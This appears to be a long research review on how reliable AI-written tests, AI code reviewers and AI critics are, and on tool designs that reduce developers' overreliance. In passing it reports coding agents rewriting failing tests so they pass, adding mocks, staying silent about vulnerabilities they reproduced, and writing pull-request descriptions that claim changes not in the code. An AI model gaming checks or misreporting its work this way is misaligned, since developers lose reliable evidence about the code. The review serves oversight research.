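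Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched 1.2 million commits from 2025 for mocks. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by coding agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. In projects where agents were more active, the figures were 36% and 28%. They suggest that tests with mocks may be easier to generate. They did not measure whether the tests missed more bugs, and agents may have worked on code that needed more mocks.

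### What a pass is worth

Passing tests are more reassuring when the tests catch more of the wrong code. Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs are wrong, and correct programs always pass.

| Share of wrong programs the tests catch | Wrong programs that pass | All programs that pass | Wrong among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 840 | 4.8% |
| 30% | 140 | 940 | 14.9% |
| 0% | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |

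In general, if *w* is the share of code that is wrong and *c* is the share of wrong code that the tests catch, the share still wrong after a pass is:

w(1 − c) / (1 − wc)

When code passes good tests, the risk that it is wrong falls from 20% to about 5%. If the tests catch only 30% of wrong programs, the risk falls only to about 15%, although the programmer sees the same green check marks. If an agent rewrites every failing test until it passes, the tests catch nothing and the risk stays at 20%.

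*c* has to describe the mistakes the AI actually makes. Researchers usually estimate it by injecting small faults, but Hamidi and colleagues found that tests good at catching injected faults were not much better at catching the models' own mistakes. A model is also likely to miss its own misreadings when it writes the tests. Tests that catch 80% of injected faults may therefore catch a much smaller share of an agent's real mistakes.

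Correct code doesn't always pass AI-written tests either. When Huang and colleagues gave their older models only the description of each task, the models wrote at least one test that a correct program would fail for about 52% of the tasks.

False alarms like these make it tempting to change the test instead of the code. Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs are wrong, and the tests catch 80% of the wrong programs but also fail 30% of the correct ones. Then 160 wrong programs and 240 correct ones would fail. Someone who blamed the test every time would be right 60% of the time, but would let through all 160 wrong programs the tests had caught.

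### Tests written from the rule

A model that writes tests from the description, before any code exists, can't copy the code's mistakes. It also can't discard a test for failing, because there is no code to run it on. The tests can still be wrong if the model misreads the description and nobody who knows what the software should do checks the expected results.

AI-written tests seem to catch bugs fairly well on short tasks when the model is given only a description of the task. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, tests written this way caught 69% of the faulty programs, more than tests written from prompts that included the faulty code. The researchers advise giving a model only the description if the code might be wrong.

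A model can also write tests from a bug report, which describes what went wrong. *Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers* (2022) showed that tests written this way reproduced 251 real bugs, 33.5% of those studied. This is easier than finding a new bug, because someone had already noticed each of these.

*LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* presents TrickCatcher, a tool for finding bugs in programs that already pass their tests. A model writes several variants of the program and, from the specification, a generator of test inputs. The tool runs the original and the variants on the same inputs and looks for different outputs, so the model never has to supply the right answer. If most versions of the shipping function let an order of 50 ship free and one doesn't, at least one of them has a bug. If every version contains the same misreading, the outputs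 match and the tool misses the bug.

Sion and April studied whether a separate tester helps, using three services whose behavior depends on earlier requests and seeding them with 46 faults. A model that started fresh, without the builder's conversation, caught more of the faults than the builder's own tests did (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons). It also pointed out ambiguities in the specification and rarely wrote a test with the wrong expected result.

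A tester from another AI provider caught no more faults than the fresh one. This suggests that separating the tester from the builder's work helps more than changing the model. But the builder's original programs were correct, so it had not misread the specification in a way that affected them. Its tests had missed some interactions between features. The experiment therefore can't show whether a different model would help when the builder has misunderstood the requirement, the case where it should help most.

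### Do people trust these tests?

No one appears to have measured how much people trust AI-written tests, or how often they accept wrong code because of one. Charoosaei and colleagues simulated a developer who accepts every generated test without checking it, so their results show only what would happen if developers behaved that way.

Merge decisions are the nearest thing to evidence. Banik and colleagues found that agent-written pull requests whose tests had the strongest oracles had 28% higher odds of being merged, after adjusting for pull request size, project popularity, agent, type of task and programming language. Before adjustment, projects merged 59.7% of these pull requests and 72.6% of those with only weak oracles, but the ones with the strongest oracles were much larger and came from more popular projects.

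Reviewers may have noticed the better tests, or the better tests may have come with better code. The records don't show whether anyone read the assertions. To separate these explanations, researchers could give people the same faulty function with no tests, with passing tests that confirm the fault, or with passing tests that miss it, and count how many accept it in each case.

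## How reliable are AI code reviewers now?

The best AI reviewers now find most of the bugs that people later confirm in open-source code. They do much worse on faulty code that has already passed some tests, and several leading models approve most of it. The harm from relying on a reviewer depends on how many bugs it finds. GPT-4, the model in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, found 42% of the injected defects, so the experiment is a poor guide to the effects of relying on a current model.

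### Recall, precision and false alarms

*Recall* is the share of faults a reviewer finds. *Precision* is the share of its warnings that are right. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct code it flags.

Suppose an AI reviews 100 changes, 70 right and 30 wrong, and flags 18 of the wrong ones and 7 of the right ones. Its recall is 60% (18 of 30), its precision is 72% (18 of 25), and its false-alarm rate is 10% (7 of 70). A reviewer that flagged every change would have perfect recall but be useless, so recall means little without the false-alarm rate.

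Precision also depends on how many of the changes are wrong. If only 5 of the 100 changes were wrong, the same reviewer would flag 3 of them and about 10 of the correct changes, so its precision would fall to about 24%.

### Bugs that people confirmed

CRBugBench, the benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measures the share of known bugs that AI agents find in 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Reviewers had caught half of these bugs before merging, and the other half surfaced afterward. The agents could search the project and run its code, but nobody told them there was a bug. A bug counted as found if one of the agent's five top-ranked comments described it.

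| Model | Bugs caught before merging | Bugs that surfaced later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 44.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 33.0% |

Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 are only five months apart. But a team that picks a small, cheap model may get less than half the recall of the best model, and its developers may not know which model wrote the review comments.

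Agents had 2.6 times the odds of finding a bug when it was visible in the changed lines. They did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of files, and on usability bugs. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large private codebases, where 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects.

Agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one change to Selenium, a browser-testing tool, every model approved a faulty condition because it was described as working as intended in both a code comment and the pull request's description. Running the code might have exposed some of these errors, but the agents did so in only 8% of their steps.

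CRBugBench doesn't measure precision, because a comment about something other than the known bug may also be right. It also leaves out bugs nobody has found yet. If those are harder to spot, the agents' true recall is lower than the recall in the table.

### Wrong code that passes its tests

Faulty code that looks finished is harder for a reviewer to stop. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All passed the original tests, but stricter tests and a recheck of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at different *effort* settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose software uses AI reviewers in this way.

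| Model | Wrong patches accepted: low effort | Wrong patches accepted: high effort | Correct patches rejected: high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% |

Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable. A model rechecked the 55 wrong patches and judged that, for 32 of them, the bug report didn't require what the stricter test checked for. It found a clear requirement in only six cases, and Opus at high effort accepted one of those.

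Of the 290 AI reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect in their comments. A developer who looks only at the verdict would miss these warnings.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), ten models reviewed pairs of implementations, one right and one wrong, that the same agent had written for the same request. The reviewers could write and run tests, but they were right only 53% of the time. Seven of them, including Opus 5.5, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all GPT models, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

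Both this study and CRBugBench included Claude Opus 5, so newer models alone don't explain the gap between their results. CRBugBench gives credit for a comment that describes the bug, while Cuadron and Gupta required the reviewer to reject the code. In their study, an agent had also submitted the wrong implementations as finished, usually after testing them, so many of the easy mistakes were probably gone.

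Detection also depends on how many times the model reads the code and what it is told to look for. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 110 faulty Python programs that had passed their visible tests. It flagged 10.7% of them in a single reading. Over eight readings, it flagged 30.0% at least once, along with 16.0% of correct programs. In a smaller comparison, adding one sentence that told the reviewer to look for what the visible tests didn't cover raised the number of faulty programs flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56.

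Reviewers can't reliably catch violations of a rule that nobody wrote down. Three groups of models all missed the same 57 of Dong's faulty programs, and two model raters judged that for 44 of these, the description didn't determine the right answer.

### Models reviewing their own code

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had agents fill in missing code in C and C++ projects where similar code nearby contained a vulnerability. When an agent reproduced the flaw, the researchers asked it: "Review the implementation you just wrote. Does it contain any bugs?" The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 64.2%, GLM 5.3 in 69.7% and GPT-6 Astra in 75.8%.

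Agents rarely mentioned the flaw unprompted. In their final messages, Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8% of cases, and GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did. A programmer who assumes code is safe because the agent gave no warning is relying on a check the agent may not have made.

*Broken by Default* (2026) reports that models asked to look for security vulnerabilities in their own code identified 70 of 89 proven ones (78.7%).

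*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested whether models noticed when their own updates to old Python code had changed what it did. They caught about 68% of such changes overall, but the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. One source of these changes was division, since dividing 7 by 2 gives 3 in Python 2 but 3.5 in Python 3. Several models explained this difference correctly and then said that the program's behavior was unchanged.

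The 69.9% and 78.7% come only from vulnerable code, so they don't show how often the same models would have flagged safe code. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) measured both kinds of error. On 100 problems, a model reviewing its own answers rejected 85% of the wrong ones, while a reviewer from another model family rejected 56%. But the self-reviewer also rejected 18 of the 52 correct answers, and the other model rejected only one. About 69% of the self-reviewer's rejections were therefore correct, compared with about 96% of the other model's.

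### Does a second model help?

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an author and a reviewer from the same model family share blind spots. If so, a second review by the same family catches much less than it would if the two models missed errors independently.

Whether a model is worse at finding its own mistakes than another model's is harder to establish, because models also differ in ability. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and returned either the original program or a rewritten one. The table shows the share of problems solved:

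| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own programs considerably when it reviewed them, so it could catch some of its own mistakes. When it reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's programs helped most, but the results were no better than what Claude produced alone. Using the stronger model seems to have mattered more than using two different models.

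Dong's results also show that a difference in strictness can look like a blind spot. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs, and a stronger Claude model flagged 26.4 percentage points fewer of the faulty ones than GPT-5.6 Terra did. But it also flagged fewer correct programs (3.3%, compared with 16.0%). When Dong counted any comment as a flag, instead of only objections serious enough to block the code, the Claude model flagged more of the faulty programs, 59.1% compared with 34.5%.

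The best evidence for mixing models comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Song also had no raw model output for the Opus 4.6 reviews, so those records are hard to verify.

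On CRBugBench, combining reviews from different models worked no better than combining reviews from the same model. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs. Combining three of its reviews raised this to 60.8%, and combining reviews from three different models raised it to 59.8%. Each combination cost about 3.5 times as much as the single review.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of work on groups of AI agents, cites a panel of nine model judges from seven families that amounted to about two independent votes. That result concerns AI judges in general, but it is a reason not to treat approvals from two AI reviewers as two independent checks.

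### What people notice and AI doesn't

In the study by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's comments overlapped little with people's, and the overlap didn't clearly vary with the kind of issue. Showing the model more of the pull request lowered the overlap.

The newer agents in CRBugBench also complemented human reviewers. The agents were better than people at catching severe bugs and reliability problems but worse at catching maintainability problems. The benchmark's creators calculate that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9%, and the two together would catch 82.1%.

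The 50% reflects how the bugs were chosen, half from human reviews and half from problems found later, so it doesn't measure human skill. The 82.1% combines all of the first half with the 64.2% of the second half that Opus 5 found. It assumes that people would search just as well after reading the AI's comments, which the experiments on AI-assisted review leave in doubt.

Developers' replies give some idea of precision in ordinary use. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, in 239 projects between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

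In 42% of rejections, the developer had chosen the design on purpose or preferred another style, so the comment wasn't necessarily wrong. False positives, where the AI reported a problem that didn't exist, made up 43.3% of rejections, or about 24% of all comments studied. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that code for loading pages of results could loop forever, but the developer explained that the server controlled when the loading stopped.

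These figures cover only comments that got a reply, about 9% of the CodeRabbit comments in those projects. A language model classified most of the replies and was told to count a reply as a rejection unless it clearly showed agreement or brought in a colleague. Developers can also wrongly reject a warning. Acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month, which suggests the tool was improving.

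### What a reviewer's silence is worth

An AI reviewer that raises no objection does lower the chance that the code is wrong, but often not by much. The earlier formula for passing tests applies here too, once it allows for false alarms. With *w* again the share of code that is wrong, *r* the reviewer's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share still wrong after approval is:

w(1 − r) / [w(1 − r) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

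The table applies this to a project where 20% of changes are wrong:

| Reviewer | Recall | False-alarm rate | Still wrong after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings (Dong) | 30% | 16% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low effort (Shen and colleagues) | 22% | 6% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort (Shen and colleagues) | 55% | 6% | 11% |
| Hypothetical better reviewer | 90% | 6% | 3% |

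Approval from Opus 5.5 would roughly halve the risk, while approval from either of the weaker reviewers would barely change it. The calculation assumes the project's mistakes are like those in the experiments. If they are easier to spot, approval would reduce the risk more.

When an AI reviewer flags nothing, that is better evidence against an obvious error in a ten-line change than against a missing permission check that depends on code in another file. Repeating the review helps a little, but in Dong's experiment the eighth review increased recall by only 1.9 percentage points.

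AI reviewers may rarely leave a pull request without any comments. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request in CRBugBench, so a developer would more often have to interpret the lack of a comment on particular lines. The developer can't tell whether the model checked such a line and found it correct, detected a problem but rated it unimportant, or never checked the line.

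## Which changes to tools and procedures reduce overreliance?

The remedy with the best evidence is to have programmers confirm a few small tests before they see any code. In one experiment, this roughly doubled the share of correct judgements, but only 15 people took part and the faulty code came from GPT-3.5. Highlighting doubtful code can speed up repairs, but only if the highlights fall on real errors. For most other remedies, including nearly everything proposed for coding agents, nobody has measured whether they reduce the amount of wrong code people accept.

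### Highlighting doubtful code

Programmers who don't have time to read all the generated code could start with the riskiest parts if the tool marked them. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes, so the obvious method is to highlight the improbable ones. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with highlighting the tokens that programmers are most likely to edit.

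The two methods often mark different code. When a model names a new variable, it has many reasonable options, so even a good name can have a low probability. A model can also give a high probability to code that is wrong.

Thirty employees of a US technology company each corrected errors in three short Python programs that OpenAI's Codex had written in 2022. Each person worked on one program without highlights, one with improbable tokens highlighted and one with likely edits highlighted. To find the likely edits, the researchers had six other programmers correct each program beforehand and marked the tokens that at least four of them had changed.

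| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

People were faster when the tokens they were likely to edit were highlighted than when improbable tokens were highlighted (p = 0.003). The advantage over no highlights is less certain (p = 0.066), and the differences in tests passed were not significant. Highlighting improbable tokens brought no clear benefit on any measure.

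Highlighting the likely-edit tokens raised the share of them that participants edited or deleted from 46.5% to 64.7%. But several participants assumed that code without highlights was correct, and a developer might make the same mistake about code on which an AI reviewer leaves no comments.

Tools can't highlight missing code, so programmers who rely on highlights may overlook an omission. In one program from the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, removing the only highlighted token made the program pass every test, but it still failed in an unusual case because the code for that case was missing. Three of the nine people who saw likely edits highlighted submitted the program in this state, compared with two of the eleven who saw no highlights. These numbers are too small to show that the highlights caused the mistake. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown any reduction in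 *automation bias*, the tendency to favor a machine's suggestions over other evidence.

The likely-edit highlights were also a best case, because they were based on corrections people had already made to the same programs. A real tool would have to predict edits to new code, and one trained on past edits would miss the errors that programmers never notice. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) studies how to predict which lines and tokens need changing.

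A model's own confidence is still a poor guide to whether its code is correct. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that confidence in the least confident tenth of each program's tokens did not reliably separate correct programs from incorrect ones. On one benchmark, two of the models were more confident about these tokens when the program was wrong. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) found that uncertainty estimates computed in a single run of the model tracked correctness only weakly.

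### Confirming small tests

A programmer may find it easier to say what a function should return than to find a fault in its code. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool built on this idea. A model writes several versions of a function and several tests. TiCoder asks the programmer whether a given test is right, then removes every version that contradicts the answer.

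Suppose a model writes five versions of the earlier shipping function, and three of them wrongly charge for an order of exactly 50. TiCoder might show the programmer the test `shipping(50) == 5` to confirm or reject. A programmer who knows the shop's rule rejects it, and TiCoder discards the three faulty versions, so the programmer doesn't have to spot a `>` that should have been `>=`.

TiCoder prefers questions that divide the remaining versions evenly. If *p* versions pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is:

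min(p, f) / max(p, f)

The test in the example scores 2/3, while a test that all five versions pass scores 0, because the answer would not help choose between them.

In the user study, 15 Microsoft employees and doctoral students each completed three tasks. Each task had four wrong suggestions written by GPT-3.5 and one correct suggestion from the public benchmark that supplied the task. Participants had to identify the correct suggestion or say that there was none. They could run the code but not edit it.

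| | No test questions | Judge whether a test is right | Supply the correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Judging tests significantly increased the share of correct judgements (p = 0.001), but supplying outputs did not increase it significantly. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the reported mental load. The time differences were not significant, so there was no sign that answering the questions slowed people down. 84% isn't a possible share of 15 people, so the percentages of correct judgements may be adjusted or leave out some attempts.

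The questions helped partly by removing wrong suggestions, which usually left three or four to choose from. That raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to between 25% and 33%, far too little to explain the whole improvement. The tests may also have helped people understand the task and check the remaining suggestions.

The conditions favored TiCoder, however. Fakhoury and colleagues chose tasks for which the model could write useful tests, and each test caught at least one wrong suggestion. AI-written tests often miss bugs, so the benefit in ordinary work is probably smaller. The researchers also warn that the method may not suit code whose tests need elaborate setup.

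The main drawback is that a wrong answer removes all the correct versions of the code. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the test `find_First_Missing([1,2,4,6]) == 0` correctly accepted it. When participants had to supply the output themselves, half answered 3. The researchers suspect that some people would also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it, which would move the overreliance from the code to the test. They recommend letting people skip a question when they are unsure.

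### Explanations and trust signals

Explanations and confidence scores are common proposals, but there is little evidence about how they affect what programmers accept. In *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (2023), 12 developers discussed mock-ups of usage statistics, confidence scores and settings for controlling the assistant. They thought low-confidence highlights would show them where to look. One warned that confidence scores could make people "more likely to accept without critically thinking about a suggestion", or lead them to reject a good one.

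Another developer said that seeing how much time the assistant had saved would make them depend on it more. Time saved in the past doesn't show whether the next suggestion is right, so displaying it could easily increase overreliance. The study collected opinions about designs and did not measure which suggestions developers accepted.

A written explanation can be wrong, and *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier research in which even incorrect explanations increased reliance on AI. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), one participant chose a suggestion partly because its opening comment said that the code sorted ties alphabetically, which it didn't.

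That experiment tested *live programming*, which displays the values that each line produces and updates them as the programmer edits. Eight participants had this display, and nine had to run the code and print values themselves.

On one task, three of the nine people without the display submitted a wrong program without noticing the error, while nobody with the display did. On another, three people without it ran out of time before they finished checking the suggestions. The paper counts these three people as underrelying on the AI, although running out of time is not the same as rejecting correct code. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.206 for both), nor were the differences in time. The display is promising because it makes checking easier, but the tasks were small and self-contained, and the display needs a complete program with suitable example inputs.

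### Warnings and forced pauses

A tool can also make people think before they use its code. In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) designed seven techniques to make students do this. Students might have to put scrambled lines in order, find errors the AI had inserted on purpose, or predict a variable's value at each step.

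After a first study with 82 students, the researchers refined two of the techniques and tested them with 42 more. In the more successful one, students explained what each step should do before the tool revealed the matching line of code. These students judged how well they could write similar code without AI more accurately than students who immediately received the finished code and an explanation, and they did not report a higher mental load.

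This is about how accurately people judge their own skill. The study didn't measure whether the students became better at noticing wrong AI code, and professionals might find such exercises intolerable.

Researchers call these obstacles *cognitive forcing functions*. In an experiment outside programming with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues found that the obstacles reduced overreliance but people liked them less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off in AI-assisted work generally. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to get past a required explanation by typing something meaningless.

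No one appears to have published a controlled trial in which programmers saw security warnings on AI-written code. An obvious warning to test is a reminder to ask the assistant for a security review, since asking for one fixed many of the flaws in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment. But warnings are easy to ignore. *From Preventive to Reactive* cites earlier research in which developers avoided security scanners because the warnings did not tell them what to do.

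The evidence on pauses is even weaker for coding agents. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who automatically accepted an agent's changes understood the code less well than those who reviewed each file. The study had only 27 agent users. Because they chose how to work, those who understood less may have been more inclined to accept everything. The paper suggests having agents nudge such users to review the code, but it didn't test this.

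In Wu and colleagues' survey, 66% of the respondents who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task wanted it to check with them when instructions were ambiguous. It is unknown whether such check-ins would reduce errors, and more requests could lead to more hasty approvals, which many respondents already admitted to.

### Help with reviewing an agent's changes

Agents can change many files at once, so several recent tools summarize the changes for the reviewer. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) shows the project as a diagram and marks the parts the agent modified. In a randomized trial, eight developers used it and eight had only the chat window. Each completed three tasks on an open-source project, with 15 minutes for each.

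People who had the diagram and people who had only the chat window understood the new features about equally well overall, with median scores of 6.0 and 5.5 out of 16. Those with the diagram seemed to know more about how the parts were connected and less about where the code was. They also kept a steadier pace, while those with only the chat window slowed down by a median of 4.5 minutes on the later tasks.

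People trusted the agent slightly less with the diagram (17 out of 20, compared with 18), but lower trust doesn't necessarily mean less overreliance. All 48 attempts passed their tests, and nobody planted defects that the tests would miss, so the trial could not show whether the diagram helps people reject wrong code.

In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 12 developers use a similar tool on their own projects for a week. The tool compares the structure of the software before and after an agent's edit. Participants said it helped them see whether the agent had changed more than they asked for and notice features it had removed. The study had no comparison group. Sahni, Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the developers felt more confident in their own evaluation, but in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people often felt confident about code that still had a defect.

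Another proposal is to attach evidence to the pull request, because an agent's description of its own work is not always reliable. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 23,247 agent-written pull requests in which the most common mismatch between description and code was a description that claimed changes the code did not contain.

Estes and colleagues propose extracting a short summary from the record of what the agent read, edited and ran. Each item would point to the step it came from, and the summary would separate what the agent claimed from what the record shows. It would also state whether a passing check was part of the project or a script the agent had written for itself. This would help reviewers discount tests that only confirm the agent's mistake, though they would still have to judge whether the project's tests exercised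 the change.

Rahman and colleagues likewise recommend separating generated claims from evidence that a person has checked. Neither proposal has been tested in a trial, but Estes and colleagues plan one in which reviewers see the code changes alone, with the agent's full record, or with the extracted summary.

### Recording findings before seeing the AI's comments

A team could also have reviewers read the code and write down any problems and a provisional verdict before they open the AI's comments. This should keep their search independent, because comments they haven't seen can't draw their attention toward some lines and away from others. Tufano and colleagues suspected that their AI reviews drew attention in this way.

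Suppose a change contains ten defects. The reviewer would find five alone, and the AI finds six, including three of the reviewer's five. If the reviewer records those five before reading the AI's comments and then accepts the correct ones, the review reports eight defects. A reviewer who reads the AI's comments first could also reach eight by searching just as hard afterward. But if that reviewer searches less carefully and finds only one of the four defects the AI missed, the total is seven.

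Finding the extra defect takes time because the reviewer has to search the code fully without help and then read the AI's comments. A reviewer who starts from the comments might skip part of that search. Reviewers would also get any useful reminders later and would have to look at the code again to benefit from them.

The procedure could also fail if reviewers write a token comment and move on because they know an AI review is waiting. Others may become attached to their first verdict and dismiss a correct AI comment that contradicts it, which would be underreliance.

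*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends requiring people to give their own answer before they see the agent's, but no one appears to have tested this with code reviewers. The closest trial was at WirelessCar, where one version of the assistant responded only when the reviewer asked a question, but reviewers did not have to record anything before asking.

Until someone runs that test, this order is easiest to justify for changes where a missed defect would do serious damage. Applying it to every pull request would be hard for teams that already lack time for review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns that adding such a step without relaxing an impossible deadline may leave people less time to think.

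### Counting the right code that people reject

A remedy can reduce the acceptance of wrong code simply by making people accept less of everything, as the AI label did in the earlier example. Take the programmer from the first example, who accepted 65 of 70 right suggestions and 21 of 30 wrong ones, and imagine two remedies:

| | No remedy | Better checking | General wariness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 21 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
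| Right suggestions accepted | 65 of 70 | 62 of 70 | 28 of 70 |
| Overreliance rate | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Underreliance rate | 7% | 11% | 60% |

Better checking and general wariness each stop 12 wrong suggestions, so they would look equally good in a study that reported only the overreliance rate. But general wariness also loses 37 right suggestions, compared with 3 for better checking, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong suggestion does more than about three times as much harm as losing a right one. Researchers should also count the time that either remedy may take.

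Few existing trials allow a comparison of overreliance and underreliance. Every program in the highlighting experiment contained errors, so participants had no correct program to reject. In the TiCoder study, people could fail by choosing a wrong suggestion or by saying that none was right, but the results combine both failures in a single score. The live programming study reported overreliance and underreliance separately, with three cases of each.

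Estes and colleagues plan to use how often reviewers approve incorrect changes as their main measure. A reviewer who rejected every pull request would get a perfect score, so the researchers will also need to report how many correct changes reviewers reject.

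## What happens when people judge model-written code with AI critiques?

People write more thorough reviews of model-written code when an AI critic helps them, but they also include some problems the critic invented. It is less clear whether they judge the code more accurately. The main evidence is OpenAI's study of its critic, CriticGPT, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which mostly measured the quality of critiques. When the researchers tested people's verdicts on the code, the critic did not significantly improve them. Few later experiments have combined human judges, model-written code and an AI critic, and none appears to have measured how often people accept a wrong critique.

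### How the procedure works

AI companies train many of their models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. In *critique-assisted evaluation*, an AI critic comments on each output before the person rates it. For code, the steps are:

1. A model writes one or more programs in response to a request.
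2. An AI critic quotes passages of the code and explains what it thinks is wrong with them.
3. A person reads the request, the code and the comments, then rates the program or picks the better of two.
4. A *reward model* learns from many such judgements to predict how people would rate new programs.
5. Training adjusts the first model to write programs that the reward model scores highly.

If the aim is only to evaluate a model, the procedure ends at step 3.

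Suppose a model writes two versions of the earlier shipping function, one with the faulty `>` and one with the correct `>=`. The critic points out that the first version charges shipping on an order of exactly 50. The rater checks the shop's rule and picks the second version, so training favors correct code. But if the critic wrongly objects to the `>=` and the rater believes it, the reward model learns to score the buggy version higher.

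Developers use AI critics because raters miss many bugs in code they did not write. The contractors in OpenAI's study had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. Some also didn't know the libraries involved, and some bugs were hard to find.

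### Training a critic on planted bugs

To get programs with known faults for training CriticGPT, OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had found it in code review. The contractors ran an existing critic on the altered code up to three times and were supposed to keep a bug only if the critic missed it at least once. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

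The same contractors then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one their own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained trivial complaints or invented bugs. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to score well on it.

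A long critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. OpenAI controlled this balance by generating 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest value of:

reward model score + *m* × number of passages criticized

A higher *m* favors longer critiques. Suppose one critique comments on three passages and scores 2.0, while another comments on six and scores 1.4. The shorter one wins 2.3 to 2.0 when *m* is 0.1, but the longer one wins 3.2 to 2.9 when *m* is 0.3. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance would be best for training a model.

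### More bugs caught, more bugs invented

The researchers tested the critics on two sets of faulty code, one with planted bugs and one with ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a contractor had already noticed. ChatGPT's mistakes were generally less severe and easier to find than the planted bugs. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and nobody rated their own.

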